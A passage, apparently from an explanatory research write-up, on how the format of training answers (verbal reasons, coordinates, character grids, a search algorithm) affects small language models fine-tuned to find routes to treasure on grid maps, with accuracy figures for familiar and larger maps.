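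A test on familiar sizes would have shown only modest differences between these answers, while the differences were much larger when the treasure was far away. But the answers differ in content and length as well as format. Coordinates record where the player is after each move, an intermediate result that the verbal reasons leave out, and the combined answers are longer.

A comparison of notations comes closer to isolating the effect of format. Neuhaus and colleagues also drew the maps as grids of characters, in both the questions and the answers. After each move, a grid contains the same information as a list of coordinates. On familiar-sized maps, the student trained on grids was right 90% of the time, compared with 93% for the student trained on coordinates. On maps with distant treasure, the figures were 19% and 75%. One possible reason is that a move changes a single coordinate by one,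 whereas in a grid the player's symbol moves to a place in the text that depends on the width of the map. The notation of the questions changed too, so the layout of the answers may not explain the whole difference.

Training probably taught the model something about finding a route. After fine-tuning, it was right on 83% of maps that were larger and had more distant treasure than those in training, which surface imitation can't explain. It also seems unlikely that fine-tuning only drew out an ability the model already had, since the model was right on just 3% of these maps beforehand, though a better prompt might have raised that 3%.

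Even on maps of familiar size, the student trained on reasons and coordinates was right only 6% of the time when the shortest route needed at least five turns. It may have learned to head for the treasure and step round holes, which fails when the route has to double back. The student trained on the search algorithm was right 46% of the time. Training on another 1,000 maps whose routes needed all four directions raised its accuracy on larger maps of that kind from 17% to 55%.

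The best layout also depended on the student model. With Qwen3.5-4B, a newer model, coordinates alone did slightly better than reasons and coordinates together. Before this training, Qwen3.5-2B already scored 98% on familiar map sizes and 78% on larger maps with distant treasure. Training on reasons and coordinates lowered the first score by only one point but lowered the second to 50%.
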